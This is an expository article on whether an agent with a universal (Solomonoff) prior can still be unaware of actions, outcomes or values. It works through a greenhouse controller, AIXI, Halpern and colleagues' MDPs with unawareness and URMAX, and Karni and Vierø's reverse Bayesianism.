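# Unawareness of actions, outcomes and values under a complete predictive prior

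## What a universal prior covers, and why it might seem to rule out unawareness

An agent is unaware of a possibility when it has never conceived of it. Standard Bayesian decision theory has no obvious place for unawareness, because the agent starts with a fixed list of everything that might be the case, assigns probabilities across the list, and updates them as evidence comes in. People's lists have gaps, and since about 1980 philosophers, and later economists, have argued over what a rational agent should do when it finds one.

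A universal prior is a probability distribution over everything an agent might observe, and it gives some weight to every hypothesis that a computer program can express. Ray Solomonoff proposed one in 1964, and Marcus Hutter later built on it to define AIXI, an idealised agent that acts as well as predicts. Such a prior seems to rule out unawareness, at least for an ideal agent, because it leaves no hypothesis to become aware of. But a decision also requires actions to choose among, outcomes to tell apart and something to value, and it is far from obvious that a complete set of predictions makes those complete too.

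### Solomonoff's mixture

In an example constructed for this reference, a greenhouse controller receives an hourly reading of "dry" or "moist" from a soil sensor. For now, the controller only has to predict the readings. A hypothesis is a rule that assigns a probability to each finite string of readings. Under one such rule, the readings alternate. Under another, each reading is moist with probability 0.7, regardless of earlier readings. Both rules can be written as short programs, as can many more arbitrary ones, such as a rule that readings are moist in prime-numbered hours and dry in all others.

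Solomonoff's idea was to use all of them at once, as a weighted sum:

$$\xi(x)=\sum_{\nu} w_\nu\,\nu(x)$$

Here $x$ is a string of readings and $\nu$ runs over the hypotheses. Every weight $w_\nu$ is positive, and the weights sum to at most one. To predict the next reading, the controller divides the probability of the string with that reading added by the probability of the string so far. This amounts to updating the weights by Bayes' rule, which shifts weight toward the hypotheses that gave higher probability to the observed readings.

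In *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*, Rathmanner and Hutter (2011) weight each hypothesis $\nu$ by $2^{-K(\nu)}$, where $K(\nu)$ is the length in bits of the shortest program for $\nu$. Each extra bit halves the weight. They present the formula as reconciling Epicurus's advice to keep every explanation that fits the data with Ockham's advice to prefer the simplest. Another construction gives the same prior, up to a constant factor. It defines the prior probability of a string $x$ as the probability that a universal computer, one that can run any program, produces output beginning with $x$ when its input is random coin flips. Coin flips are more likely to produce a given short program than a given long one, so simple strings are more probable.

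The class of hypotheses needs some care, since the claim that nothing is missing rests on it. The natural choice would be all computable probability distributions. But no algorithm can list exactly those, because no algorithm can tell, for every program, whether it will go on producing probabilities or get stuck. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, describe the usual way out, which is to sum over a wider class, the lower semicomputable semimeasures. "Lower semicomputable" means that a program can approach the value from below through ever better estimates, with no indication of how far it still has to go. "Semimeasure" means that the probabilities of the possible continuations may add up to less than the probability of the string so far:

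$$\nu(x\,\text{dry})+\nu(x\,\text{moist})\le\nu(x)$$

The shortfall comes from programs that print $x$ and then output nothing more. Wyeth and Hutter consider interpreting it either as the probability that the sequence ends there or as ignorance about what comes next. Every ordinary computable distribution meets both conditions, so the wider class still includes every computable hypothesis.

If a hypothesis is in the sum, there is a limit to how much worse the mixture can predict than that hypothesis does, as Sterkenburg (2026) shows in *Solomonoff Induction*. No term of the sum is negative, so $\xi(x)\ge w_\nu\,\nu(x)$ for every hypothesis and every string. The limit can be stated in log loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that a predictor gave to what then happened. A hypothesis whose shortest program takes thirty bits starts with a weight of about one in a billion, yet on any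 run of readings, however long, the mixture's total loss exceeds that hypothesis's by at most thirty bits. The proof requires only that the weights be positive, and Sterkenburg finds it unclear what the preference for simplicity adds. If the hypothesis had started with zero weight, Bayes' rule would have kept it at zero whatever the readings.

### From predictions to actions

The greenhouse controller now gets a pump. Each hour the controller chooses an action from {water, wait} and then receives a percept, the agent's input for that time step, from {dry, moist}. These two fixed sets of symbols form the interface between the agent and its environment. The history is the string of actions and percepts so far. There are four possible histories after one hour and about 280 trillion after a day.

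A hypothesis must now cover everything the controller might do. Wyeth and Hutter write $\nu(e_{1:t}\,\|\,a_{1:t})$ for the probability of the percepts $e_1$ to $e_t$ when the agent takes the actions $a_1$ to $a_t$, and they call such a function an environment. The double bar indicates that the environment assigns probabilities only to percepts, since the actions come from the agent. The probability of the percepts so far must also not depend on future actions. For example, one environment might have the soil dry out after two hours of waiting, while another has a broken pump, so that watering makes no difference. The mixture works as before, with environments in place of predictors.

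AIXI is the agent that makes the best of this mixture. In its original form each percept includes a number, the reward, and AIXI follows the policy with the highest expected total reward, where a policy is a rule that assigns an action to every possible history. The value of a policy $\pi$ is

$$V^{\pi}=\sum_{t}\sum_{h_t}\gamma_t\,r_t\,\xi^{\pi}(h_t)$$

where $h_t$ is a history of $t$ steps, $r_t$ is the last reward in it, $\gamma_t$ is a discount that makes distant rewards count for less, and $\xi^{\pi}(h_t)$ is the probability of that history under the universal mixture when the agent follows $\pi$. Wyeth and Hutter let other utility functions take the place of the reward sum, and the greenhouse controller, whose percepts contain no reward, needs one of those.

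*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) explains that AIXI has the highest expected reward averaged over all computable environments, weighted by the universal prior, but does not collect the highest reward in every environment. AIXI is also not computable, so none of the computable environments contains a copy of it, and it cannot treat itself as part of the world.

### Unawareness, low probability and logical updates

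In *Open-minded updatelessness*, a paper about agents that commit to a policy in advance, Macé, Clifton and Kollin illustrate unawareness with a board-game player who does not know a crucial rule and may discover it mid-game. In chess, that rule could be en passant, which lets a pawn capture an enemy pawn that has just advanced two squares as though it had advanced only one. A player who has never heard of the rule is unaware of it, so she does not consider the capture when she plans, even as a remote danger.

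Her brother knows the rule, but he assigns a very low probability to his opponent, a beginner, spotting the capture. He can raise that probability if the beginner's hand moves towards the pawn.

Their father knows every rule and is looking at a position in which he has a forced mate in four, but he has not seen it yet. The rules and the position already determine that the mate exists, so he only needs to calculate, without any new concept or evidence. When he finds the mate, he makes a logical update, a change of belief that comes from working out what his beliefs already implied. Macé and colleagues set aside this kind of uncertainty as a separate issue.

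Unawareness differs from low probability in what an agent can do about it. *Unintended Consequences*, a March 2026 paper on agents that revise their causal models, explains that an agent could shift a little probability onto the models she was leaving out if she knew which they were, but an unaware agent doesn't know. At most she can suspect that her picture is incomplete. The paper represents this suspicion with two extra quantities, her estimate of how likely each action is to bring a surprise and her estimate of what a surprise would be worth, without specifying what the surprise would be.

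Unawareness also differs from assigning probability zero. A Bayesian agent has degrees of belief in a certain set of propositions, and a proposition outside that set has no probability at all. According to Steele and Stefánsson's *Belief Revision for Growing Awareness*, ordinary Bayesian learning redistributes probability within the set, while a growth in awareness changes the set. In their example, you are going to the cinema and don't know what is showing, but you take the film to be in French or German, and to be a thriller or a comedy, which makes four possibilities. If you then realise that the language might be easy or difficult to follow, each of the four splits in two, and your awareness has grown by refinement. If you instead realise that the film might be a drama, you add two possibilities to the four, and your awareness has grown by expansion.

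Conditionalisation, the usual Bayesian rule for learning, doesn't cover either change. One popular proposal, from the economists Karni and Vierø, is that the old possibilities should keep their relative probabilities. Steele and Stefánsson argue that this cannot be a general rule, because what you have just thought of may affect how likely the old possibilities are relative to one another. An agent that never became aware of anything new would not need such a rule, and an agent with a universal prior might seem to be in that position.

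### The completeness argument

The argument that such an agent exists has two premises and a conclusion.

1. To be unaware of something is to leave it out of one's hypotheses.
2. The universal prior leaves out no computable hypothesis.
3. So an agent with this prior is unaware of nothing relevant to its decision.

Premise 1 fits expansion well, because none of the four possibilities included a drama before dramas came to mind. It fits refinement less well, because the film in difficult French was always among the French films, so in one sense nothing was missing. In *The Nature of Awareness Growth*, de Canson argues that orthodox Bayesianism is well suited to awareness growth because it leads to a view of such growth as refinement. A defender of the completeness argument can accommodate this by reading premise 1 strictly, to mean that a distinction is among one's hypotheses only if some of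 them differ over it. The universal prior seems to satisfy even this strict reading, since difficult French sounds different from easy French, and programs that generate one soundtrack differ from programs that generate the other.

Rathmanner and Hutter state premise 2 clearly when they discuss the problem of new theories. A scientist can use Bayes' rule to revise her belief in a theory already on her list, but the rule doesn't determine how much she should believe a theory she thought up after the data came in. They write that the universal class removes this problem in principle because it "already contains any reasonable hypothesis". In practice she can only run an approximation, so she may meet a hypothesis $H$ for the first time. She then gives it the weight $2^{-K(H)}$ that it would have had from the start and updates it on all the old evidence. A theory patched to fit the data needs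 a longer program and so gets a lower prior weight, as Greek astronomy with its epicycles does compared with Copernicus's theory.

In *On Universal Prediction and Bayesian Confirmation*, Hutter (2007) had already listed escape from this problem among the merits of Solomonoff's approach. *Don't choose theories* (2017) argues that the order in which people think of theories should not affect the result, so the result must be the same as if every theory had been available from the start. This asks a lot of the reasoner, but it means that an agent with the universal prior never has to add new hypotheses, a difficulty that other approaches must work around. Wenmackers and Romeijn let a Bayesian add hypotheses while she is learning. Sterkenburg and de Heide show that this scheme loses the classical guarantee that beliefs merge with the true hypothesis, and they offer a replacement that keeps a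 version of the guarantee.

Rathmanner and Hutter make their claim about hypotheses, so reaching the conclusion in (3) takes a further, tempting argument. Any possibility either affects what the agent will observe or doesn't. If it does, and the effect is computable, some program in the mixture reproduces it. If it doesn't, it seems irrelevant to the decision. In the greenhouse, suppose that a cat has taken to sleeping on the sensor and a gardener waters by hand on Tuesdays. The controller has no concept of a cat or a gardener, but some program in its mixture produces exactly the pattern they leave in the readings, and after enough Tuesdays that program will have gained weight.

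Premise 2 is disputed, because it is not clear that any prior is universal. Sterkenburg begins with an argument that Hilary Putnam published in 1963. Suppose that some computable predictor eventually got every computable sequence right. A program could then run the predictor at each step and append a symbol to which the predictor gave a probability of no more than one half. The resulting sequence is computable, but the predictor never settles down on it. Solomonoff's mixture avoids this argument because it is only semicomputable. But a prediction is a ratio of two of the mixture's values, and that ratio is not even semicomputable. Its estimates converge, but a later one may be worse than an earlier one. Sterkenburg concludes that there can be no universal prediction method. He adds that the choice of universal machine is a free parameter, and that two machines can give very different probabilities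 to the same sequence. *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (2022) reaches a similar conclusion on practical grounds, since nobody can run the Solomonoff prior and its computable approximations do not guarantee universal convergence. *Open Problems Related to Solomonoff Induction* extends the worry to priors built on richer logics. Such a prior gives probability zero to a device that decides every truth of its logic, because the device has no finite description in that logic. Yet if an alien claimed to own such a device, a person might think there was some small chance that the claim was honest. Putnam's argument is a proof, so no refinement of the prior can avoid it. From here on, we nevertheless assume for the sake of argument that the prior is universal. If an agent can be unaware of something even then, its unawareness does not depend on any of these objections.

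### The four inputs to a decision

Suppose the greenhouse controller's utility function gives one point for each moist reading and subtracts 0.2 for each watering, and only the next hour matters. Given the history so far, the mixture assigns "moist" a probability of 0.9 if the controller waters and 0.4 if it waits. Watering is then worth 0.9 − 0.2 = 0.7 and waiting is worth 0.4, so it waters. Over longer periods, the controller compares whole policies in the same way. For each policy, it multiplies the probability of each history by its utility and adds up the results, then picks the policy with the highest sum.

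Four things went into that calculation.

| Input | In the greenhouse | Does the universal prior range over alternatives to it? |
|---|---|---|
| Action set | {water, wait} | No |
| Percept set | {dry, moist} | No |
| Beliefs | Probability of each reading, given the history and the action | Yes, over every computable alternative |
| Utility function | Moist readings, less the cost of watering | No |

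Premise 2 concerns only the beliefs, as the formal definition shows. An environment is a function on strings of actions and percepts, so someone has to choose the two sets of symbols before writing down any hypothesis, and every hypothesis in the mixture shares them. In the greenhouse, "every computable hypothesis" means every computable way in which a string of "water" and "wait" might lead to a string of "dry" and "moist". That enormous class includes hypotheses that account for the cat, but none with a third action, because none of the strings contains a symbol for one.

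The utility function is not part of the mixture either. AIXI is defined to maximise the discounted sum of its rewards, and no evidence about rewards could revise that goal. Because the rewards arrive inside AIXI's percepts, Genewein and colleagues describe it as treating all computable reward functions as hypotheses, but these hypotheses only predict which rewards will arrive.

So the step from (2) to (3) needs support beyond premise 2. A defender could argue that the action set, the percept set and the utility function cannot be incomplete in any way that matters, or that any gap in them amounts to a missing hypothesis about percepts, which the universal prior would already cover. The argument from observable differences is of the second kind. It rests on the assumption that the agent can already receive the relevant observations, already has the actions that would make use of them, and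 already responds to whatever is at stake.

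## Discovering a new action

People speak of discovering a new action in at least three situations. In the first, an agent finds a new plan made of known outputs, as when a chess player who has known the rules for years finds a sequence of ordinary moves that had never occurred to her. In the second, an agent learns a new description of a known output, as when a gatekeeper who pulls a lever whenever a lorry arrives learns that each pull also pays a bribe to an inspector. In the third, an agent needs a new output symbol, as when the owner of the greenhouse fits a roof vent and the controller has no symbol for opening it. The completeness argument faces a serious problem only in the third situation.

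### Plans and descriptions

With a fixed interface, an agent's list of plans can be as complete as its list of hypotheses. For example, the greenhouse controller might run for three hours and choose between its two original actions at the start of each hour. A deterministic policy specifies one action before any reading arrives, one after each of the two possible first readings, and one after each of the four possible pairs of readings, which makes seven decision points. The controller's past actions add no decision points, because the policy and the readings so far determine them. With two options at each point, there are $2^7 = 128$ policies.

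One of the 128 deterministic policies is to water in the first hour, wait in the second whatever the reading, and water in the third only if both readings were dry. A gardener might never think of this policy, but an agent with unlimited computing power can't overlook it, because it computes the value of all 128 and picks the best. Adding coin tosses can't improve on that best policy, since the value of a randomized policy is an average of the values of deterministic ones.

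The list of policies soon becomes too long for any real machine. Over a day there are 16,777,215 decision points, and the number of policies has about five million digits. A real controller would overlook nearly all of these policies, though an ideal agent would not. A later section discusses whether overlooking them is unawareness or only unfinished calculation.

If the future is unlimited, there are infinitely many policies, and it is no longer obvious that one of them is best. Suppose the controller scores $1 - 1/t$ if it first waters in hour $t$, and zero if it never waters. Whichever hour it picks, the next would score higher, so no policy is best, even if the controller is aware of every policy. Wyeth and Hutter prove that a best policy exists when the utility function is continuous, which means roughly that events far enough in the future make almost no difference to the total. The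 controller's utility function isn't continuous.

The gatekeeper discovers effects of an action she already had. Her only output is still "pull", but she now believes that pulling moves money and perhaps stops the inspector from asking questions. An agent with a universal prior would already have given some weight to programs in which the inspector's behaviour depends on the number of pulls, so it could learn of the arrangement by ordinary updating. If the bribe left no trace in anything the gatekeeper could observe and she objected to it anyway, her set of actions would still be complete, and the gap would lie in what her utility function responds to.

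### A symbol outside every hypothesis

Suppose the owner connects the roof vent to a third output, "open". Since no environment $\nu$ in the controller's mixture includes a third action, $\nu(\text{moist}\,\|\,\text{open})$ is undefined. If it were zero, the controller could compare opening the vent with watering and decide against it. With three actions at seven decision points, there are $3^7 = 2{,}187$ policies. The controller searches only the 128 that never open the vent and misses the other 2,059. If it had committed in advance to one of the 128, it would have no instruction to use the vent.

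More calculation won't determine what the new action does. An environment in which the soil stays moist for two hours after each watering can be extended to the third symbol in infinitely many ways. The vent might let in rain, dry the soil within the hour, or have no effect. These extensions agree on every history that contains only watering and waiting, so a thousand hours of past readings are equally likely under each of them. Updating on those readings by Bayes' rule therefore leaves the extensions' relative weights unchanged.

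A natural repair is for the designer to build a new universal mixture over the three-symbol action set and update it on the old record, much as Rathmanner and Hutter would treat a theory that a scientist thinks of late. This gives every policy a value. It also leaves the old forecasts largely in place, since the new mixture stays within a constant factor of the old one for strings of watering and waiting. This bound holds because any old environment becomes a new one when its program gains a short instruction, such as "treat 'open' as 'wait'", and any new environment that never receives "open" works as an old one.

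The controller has much less evidence for its forecasts about the vent itself. Until it tries the vent, these forecasts depend largely on which extensions have short programs, and some of the shortest simply copy an existing action. The controller might well start by giving substantial weight to the hypothesis that the vent works like the pump, or like doing nothing. This gives it the definite forecast it needs to act, but it has no experience of the vent to support that forecast.

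The controller also cannot make the repair by Bayes' rule. Somebody has to notice the vent and add opening it to the action set, which also splits the possible states of the greenhouse according to what the vent would do in each. Until then, the controller cannot detect any loss from the old mixture. If opening the vent were worth 0.9 an hour and watering 0.7, the controller could keep watering and lose 0.2 an hour indefinitely, even if all its predictions were correct.

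### Reserving symbols in advance

A defender of the completeness argument can answer that the designer should have planned for this by giving the controller sixteen output symbols and connecting only two. Every environment in the mixture must then assign probabilities to readings after each of the sixteen. In one of these environments, the seventh symbol has no effect until hour 5,000 and opens a vent from then on. When the owner connects the vent to the seventh symbol, the interface doesn't change. The controller was already uncertain about what that symbol would do, so it can learn about the vent by ordinary updating.

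The idea extends to devices that nobody has invented yet. The designer provides one channel that carries strings of bits, and each future device responds to its own string, like a telephone to its number. *MDPs with Unawareness* (Halpern, Rong and Saxena, 2010) describes a similar setup, in which the space of potential actions is much larger than the set of actions an agent knows about. In a video game, this space might contain every combination of key presses, mouse movements and eye movements in front of a webcam. For a mathematician, it might contain every English text, since English can describe any proof technique.

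Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025), in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, also separate the universal prior from the action set. They put one prior over bit strings and read those strings as histories, using a code for the finite sets of actions and percepts the designer has chosen. With two actions, the code could be 0 for "water" and 1 for "wait". A third action would need a new code, perhaps 0, 10 and 11, and the controller would have to re-encode its record because each past "wait" would now take two bits. The prior could stay the same, but they define a separate optimal policy for each choice of sets, and the prior doesn't determine which choice to make.

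The reply is sound as far as it goes. Even on the strict reading of premise 1, the agent's hypotheses include a reserved symbol, since its effects differ between environments. The new action is now treated as an unknown effect, which the universal prior does cover. But the completeness now comes entirely from the designer's choice of channel, not from the prior. The reply also depends on some practical conditions.

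The new device has to respond to the channel. A vent with a hand crank doesn't, and neither does one that the owner connects to a port the controller's program never writes to. The controller may also affect the greenhouse without sending anything. Its processor gives off heat, which dries soil, so the controller changes the readings when it computes harder, although no output string stands for doing so. In *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Wyeth and Hutter mention a common comparison between AIXI and a person playing a video game, who affects the game only by pressing buttons. The reserved-channel reply works to the extent that this comparison fits the agent.

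Reaching a device can also take too long. On a channel that carries one bit an hour, a twenty-bit address takes twenty hours to send, which is too slow for a vent that must close before a frost. A wider channel solves this, but the designer must choose the width before knowing what the devices will be. The percept set may also be too coarse for the readings to show what a device does.

Finally, the agent needs a reason to try symbols that have never done anything. Suppose the controller cares equally about each remaining hour. Watering is worth 0.7 an hour, and an unconnected symbol is worth 0.4, the same as waiting. The controller thinks there is a 1 per cent chance that the seventh symbol is worth 0.9, and one try would show whether it is. Trying it gives up about 0.3 now for a 1 per cent chance of gaining 0.2 in every later hour, so it is worthwhile only if more than about 150 hours remain.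 With fewer hours left, a perfectly rational controller may never find the vent, even though it is aware of the seventh symbol and has considered trying it.

Halpern and colleagues point out that the space of potential actions may not match the way the agent conceives of them. A mathematician looking for a proof thinks about techniques and probably not about English texts, and someone new to a game may consider only the arrow keys. Halpern and colleagues therefore leave the larger space out of their formal model. An ideal agent could evaluate every text up to a given length, so a new proof technique would be just another plan to it. A real agent that can output any text also has a complete list of outputs, but finding a good one is as hard as before.

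### Agents that predict their own actions

AIXI predicts percepts and chooses actions. Several newer models also predict the agent's own actions. If such an agent's hypotheses cover everything it might be observed doing, it might seem that the agent could never be unaware of something it could do.

The model of Meulemans and colleagues shows why this doesn't follow. Their hypotheses are "universes", each of which gives probabilities both for the agent's next action and for the next percept. The agent's mixture of universes, $\rho$, therefore has two parts. The self-model $\rho(a\mid h)$ predicts the action $a$ after the history $h$, and the environment model $\rho(e\mid h\,a)$ predicts the percept $e$ once the action has occurred. To make a decision, the agent takes out the self-model and puts a policy $\pi$ in its place:

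$$\rho^{\pi}(h_t)=\prod_{k=1}^{t}\pi(a_k\mid h_{k-1})\,\rho(e_k\mid h_{k-1}\,a_k)$$

The agent then looks for the policy $\pi$ with the highest expected reward. Its options are the policies it searches, which assign actions from a finite set that the designer fixed beforehand. The self-model can make an action seem likely or unlikely, but it can't add one to that set. Similarly, people can be quite certain that they will blush, even though blushing isn't one of the options they are choosing between.

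Even inside the set, the agent may lack the predictions it needs to choose. The environment model divides the probability of the history with $a$ and $e$ added by the probability of the history with only $a$ added. If the agent is certain that it won't take the action $a$, both probabilities are zero and the ratio is undefined, so the agent has no forecast of what would happen if it did take $a$. Meulemans and colleagues exclude this case by requiring every history to have positive probability, a condition they call a grain of uncertainty. A single universe in which everything happens at random is enough to satisfy it.

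That condition guarantees a forecast, but the forecast may not be useful. Suppose the vent is already in the action set and the controller considers only two universes. In the first, with weight 0.99, the controller waters or waits, never opens the vent, and the soil responds to watering in the usual way. In the random universe, with weight 0.01, actions and readings are all equally likely. Conditioning on opening the vent rules out the first universe, where that action has probability zero, and moves all the weight to the random universe. The controller then expects a moist reading with probability one half, whatever it knew about the soil. A universal class would do better, since it also contains universes in which the controller sometimes opens the vent and the soil responds in an orderly way. The example shows that a forecast about a neglected action comes only from hypotheses in which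 the agent might take it.

Wyeth and Hutter's joint AIXI separates predicting from choosing in the same way. It applies the universal distribution to the whole interleaved sequence of actions and percepts, then maximises expected reward over a fixed action alphabet. Modelling the actions can even make predictions of percepts worse. In one of their examples, each percept copies the action before it, yet for some sequence of actions the joint model's probability of the correct percepts falls towards zero. The sequence is not computable, and Wyeth and Hutter assume that an adversary selects it. They don't know whether joint AIXI would ever choose it itself. They also show that rescaling the probabilities to add to one removes the failure in deterministic environments. Neither result changes the agent's options, which remain the same two symbols.

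### Searching for actions one doesn't know

Halpern and colleagues instead make discovering actions part of the decision problem. They start from a Markov decision process, a standard model in which the world is in one of a finite number of states. An action taken in a state leads to each possible next state with a fixed probability and yields a reward. In their version, a *Markov decision process with unawareness*, the agent at first knows only some of the states and actions, and it can use only the actions it knows.

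They argue that unknown states cause little trouble, because an agent that reaches one can apply standard methods from there. Unknown actions are harder to handle. An agent that doesn't suspect it is missing any can only use the ones it knows. So they study an agent that does suspect it, and give it an extra action, *explore*, which doesn't change the state but may reveal a new action. In chess, exploring corresponds to thinking, which uses time on the clock and sometimes reveals a good move.

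The chance that exploring succeeds depends on the discovery probability $D(j,t)$, the probability that the $t$-th attempt in a state finds a new action, given that $j$ actions are still missing there and all earlier attempts failed. How it changes with $t$ depends on what the agent is looking for. Someone feeling for the power button on a new phone has less surface left to check after each failure, so her chances rise. Someone looking for a proof may grow discouraged, because each failure makes it seem more likely that no proof exists. If each attempt tests a random item from a fixed list of possibilities, the chance stays constant.

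The main theorem concerns whether the agent can learn to play near-optimally. This means coming within any chosen margin of the best policy in the true process, including the actions it hasn't found yet, with a probability as close to one as desired. The answer turns on a sum:

$$\sum_{t=1}^{\infty} D(1,t)$$

If the sum is infinite, an algorithm called URMAX learns near-optimal play. No algorithm can guarantee near-optimal play if the sum is finite, no single attempt is certain to succeed, and a missing action could raise the best achievable reward. (In a process with only one state, this negative result uses $D(j,t)$, where $j$ is the number of missing actions.) The sum matters because the chance that the first $t$ attempts all fail is the product of the factors $1-D(1,1)$ to $1-D(1,t)$. When none of the factors is zero, this product tends to zero exactly when the sum is infinite. So with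 one action missing, whether near-optimal play can be guaranteed depends on whether an agent that explored forever would be certain to find that action.

A case with a finite sum comes from the paper itself. Suppose the controller knows that exactly one action is missing and that it is worth 0.9 an hour, while the best known action is worth 0.7. Let $D(1,t)=1/(t+1)^2$, so the chances of discovery are 1/4, then 1/9, then 1/16. The probability of still missing the action after $t$ attempts is

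$$\prod_{k=1}^{t}\left(1-\frac{1}{(k+1)^2}\right)=\frac{t+2}{2(t+1)}$$

This is 3/4 after one attempt, about 0.545 after ten and 0.5005 after a thousand, and it never falls to one half. The controller's expected long-run reward therefore can't exceed 0.8, halfway between 0.7 and 0.9, however patient it is. The controller may never find the action, even though it knows that the action exists and what reward it would give. Halpern and colleagues compare this to a mathematician who knows how valuable a proof of a famous conjecture would be but doesn't know how to prove it.

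Now let $D(1,t)=1/(t+1)$ instead, so the chances are 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on. These also shrink towards zero, but slowly enough that their sum is infinite. The probability of still missing the action is now

$$\frac12\times\frac23\times\cdots\times\frac{t}{t+1}=\frac{1}{t+1}$$

It is one in ten after 9 attempts and one in a thousand after 999, and the controller can make it arbitrarily small.

An agent may be able to learn, but not in reasonable time. URMAX extends an earlier algorithm, RMAX, which assumes that anything untried gives the highest possible reward, so the agent keeps trying things until it learns otherwise. URMAX adds a rule for when to stop exploring in a state. If there are $N$ states and the agent accepts an overall probability of failure $\delta$, it explores each state until the discovery probabilities of its attempts add up to $\ln(4N/\delta)$. The chance that it has missed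 an action there is then at most $\delta/(4N)$. For one state and $\delta=0.05$, the target is about 4.38, and the number of attempts the controller needs to reach it varies greatly with the discovery probabilities.

| Discovery probability | Sum over all attempts | Attempts needed | Near-optimal play |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/100 every time | Infinite | 439 | Learnable in polynomial time |
| $1/(t+1)$ | Infinite | 121 | Learnable in polynomial time |
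| Sum after $T$ attempts is only $\ln(\ln T+1)$ | Infinite | About $2\times10^{34}$ | Learnable, but in exponential time |
| $1/(t+1)^2$ | About 0.64 | Target never reached | Not learnable |

Polynomial time here means that the time grows no faster than some fixed power of $1/\delta$ and of the other quantities that measure the problem. A sum that grows at least as fast as the logarithm of the number of attempts is enough to guarantee polynomial time. The slow growth in the third row makes exponential time unavoidable, since Halpern and colleagues prove a lower bound that essentially matches URMAX's performance. They conclude that engineers should design a robot's actions themselves if the robot would take exponential time to discover them.

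Surprisingly, the impossibility holds even for an agent that knows how many actions there are, and URMAX works without that knowledge. Both results assume that $D(j,t)$ doesn't fall as $j$ rises, so that having more actions left to find never makes finding one harder. Halpern and colleagues also show that without this assumption, it matters what the agent knows about the number of missing actions. Let $D(j,t)=1/(t+j)$, which gives a probability of $j/(t+j)$ that $t$ attempts all fail. If an agent knows that at most ten actions are missing, and any are, it will find one within 190 attempts with a probability of at least 95 per cent. An agent with no such limit can't treat any number of failures as strong evidence that no actions are missing. After $t$ failures there might still be $9t$ actions missing, in which case the probability of those failures was nine in ten.

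The theorem also helps show when the reserved-channel reply works. If the channel has a finite list of symbols and the agent tests them at random, the discovery probability is constant, the sum is infinite and learning takes polynomial time. Suppose there are fourteen spare symbols, one of them is connected to the vent, and a single try shows whether a symbol works. Then 41 random attempts bring the chance of missing the working symbol below 5 per cent. Halpern and colleagues make the same point about learning to fly a helicopter, where the designer makes the list of possible control settings finite by dividing them into steps. An agent looking for something outside any such list has no similar guarantee.

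The agent also needs the discovery probability $D$. URMAX takes it as an input, and the guarantee holds only if the input is right. An agent with a universal prior could try to learn it. If the designer adds "explore" to the actions and "found" to the percepts, every environment in the mixture assigns a probability to a find after each string of attempts. The agent is then uncertain whether its action set is complete, and it can plan with that uncertainty. But in one environment in the mixture, exploring never finds anything, and each failed attempt leaves the agent's probability for that environment at least as high as before. If each attempt loses a fixed amount of reward and distant rewards count for less, the agent will eventually stop exploring, possibly before it discovers the vent. If it does find the vent, it learns from "found" only that there is a new action. URMAX learns what a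 new action does by using it many times. To do the same, a universal agent would need a mixture that covers the new action's symbol.

The later paper *MDPs with Unawareness in Robotics* (2020) applies the model to an easier kind of ignorance. Machines such as humanoid robots can vary their movements continuously. Dividing these movements into discrete steps gives a huge set of actions, and the robot is unaware of which are useful. The aim is to find a division fine enough that the best policy for the discrete problem is nearly as good as the best one for the continuous problem. Once the designer has fixed the division, every potential action is listed. The robot is then in much the same position as a controller with fourteen unexplained symbols, and better off than one with no symbol for the vent.

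## Discovering a new kind of outcome

An agent that knows all its actions must still compare what they lead to. The universal prior gives a probability to every string of readings in the greenhouse, but the owner cares about outcomes such as whether her tomatoes thrive or wilt. An outcome here is a class of situations that a decision-maker treats as the same, and someone has to choose the boundaries between classes. Two growers might agree on the probability of every string of readings even though only one has heard of blight.

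### States made from acts and consequences

Most decision theory takes the states of the world as given. *Reverse Bayesianism* (Karni and Vierø, 2010) instead constructs them from the acts an agent considers feasible and the consequences she thinks those acts might have. A state is a function that assigns one consequence to each act, including the acts she doesn't choose.

Suppose a grower can water or wait, and her plants will either thrive or wilt. There are four states.

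| Act | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 | State 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Water | Thrive | Thrive | Wilt | Wilt |
| Wait | Thrive | Wilt | Thrive | Wilt |

In state 2 the plants need water, and in state 3 they have already had enough. In general, $m$ acts and $n$ consequences give $n^m$ states, so adding an act increases the number of states to $n^{m+1}$, while adding a consequence increases it to $(n+1)^m$.

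If the grower learns that she can also open a vent, each of her four states splits into one in which the plants would thrive with the vent open and one in which they would wilt. The new act thus refines her list into $2^3=8$ states. If she instead learns that plants can get blight, which she counts as neither thriving nor wilting, the new consequence expands her list to $3^2=9$ states. The four old states remain whole, and in each of the five new ones at least one act leads to blight.

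Karni and Vierø apply their rule of keeping relative probabilities to both cases and call it reverse Bayesianism, because it scales the old states down in proportion to make room for new ones, where ordinary learning removes states and scales up the rest. If $\pi$ gives the probabilities before the discovery and $\pi'$ those after it, then for any two old states $s$ and $t$ with positive probability,

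$$\frac{\pi'(s)}{\pi'(t)}=\frac{\pi(s)}{\pi(t)}$$

When the discovery is a new act, $\pi'(s)$ means the total probability of the states into which $s$ has split.

Suppose the grower gives each of her four states a probability of 1/4. After she learns of the vent, each pair of new states must still total 1/4, but she can divide it as 1/8 and 1/8, or as 0.2 and 0.05. After she learns of blight, she gives the five new states a total probability of $p$, and each old state gets $(1-p)/4$. If $p$ is 0.2, each old state's probability falls from 0.25 to 0.2. If $p$ is 5/9 and she divides it equally, all nine states have a probability of 1/9. The rule doesn't determine $p$. Karni and Vierø reply that ordinary Bayesianism has the same limitation, since it doesn't determine the prior.

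They derive the rule from preferences. The grower thinks states 1 and 2 equally likely, so she is indifferent between a prize if state 1 holds and the same prize if state 2 holds. After she learns of blight, both bets need a payoff in the five new states. If the two bets pay the same in those states, they differ only where they differed before, and one of the axioms requires her to remain indifferent. She must therefore still think states 1 and 2 equally likely. The argument extends to unequal probabilities if a bet can pay out a lottery ticket. If she thinks state 1 twice as likely as state 2, she values a half chance of the prize in state 1 as much as the certain prize in state 2, and she must still do so after learning of blight.

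The model also allows people to discover a link between an act and a consequence they already knew about. During the French attempt to build the Panama Canal, doctors stood the legs of hospital beds in bowls of water to keep ants away, and the bowls bred the mosquitoes that carried yellow fever. The doctors knew about the bowls and the disease but saw no connection between them. In the model, they assigned probability zero to the states that connected the two. Reverse Bayesianism lets such states gain probability, which ordinary updating can't do.

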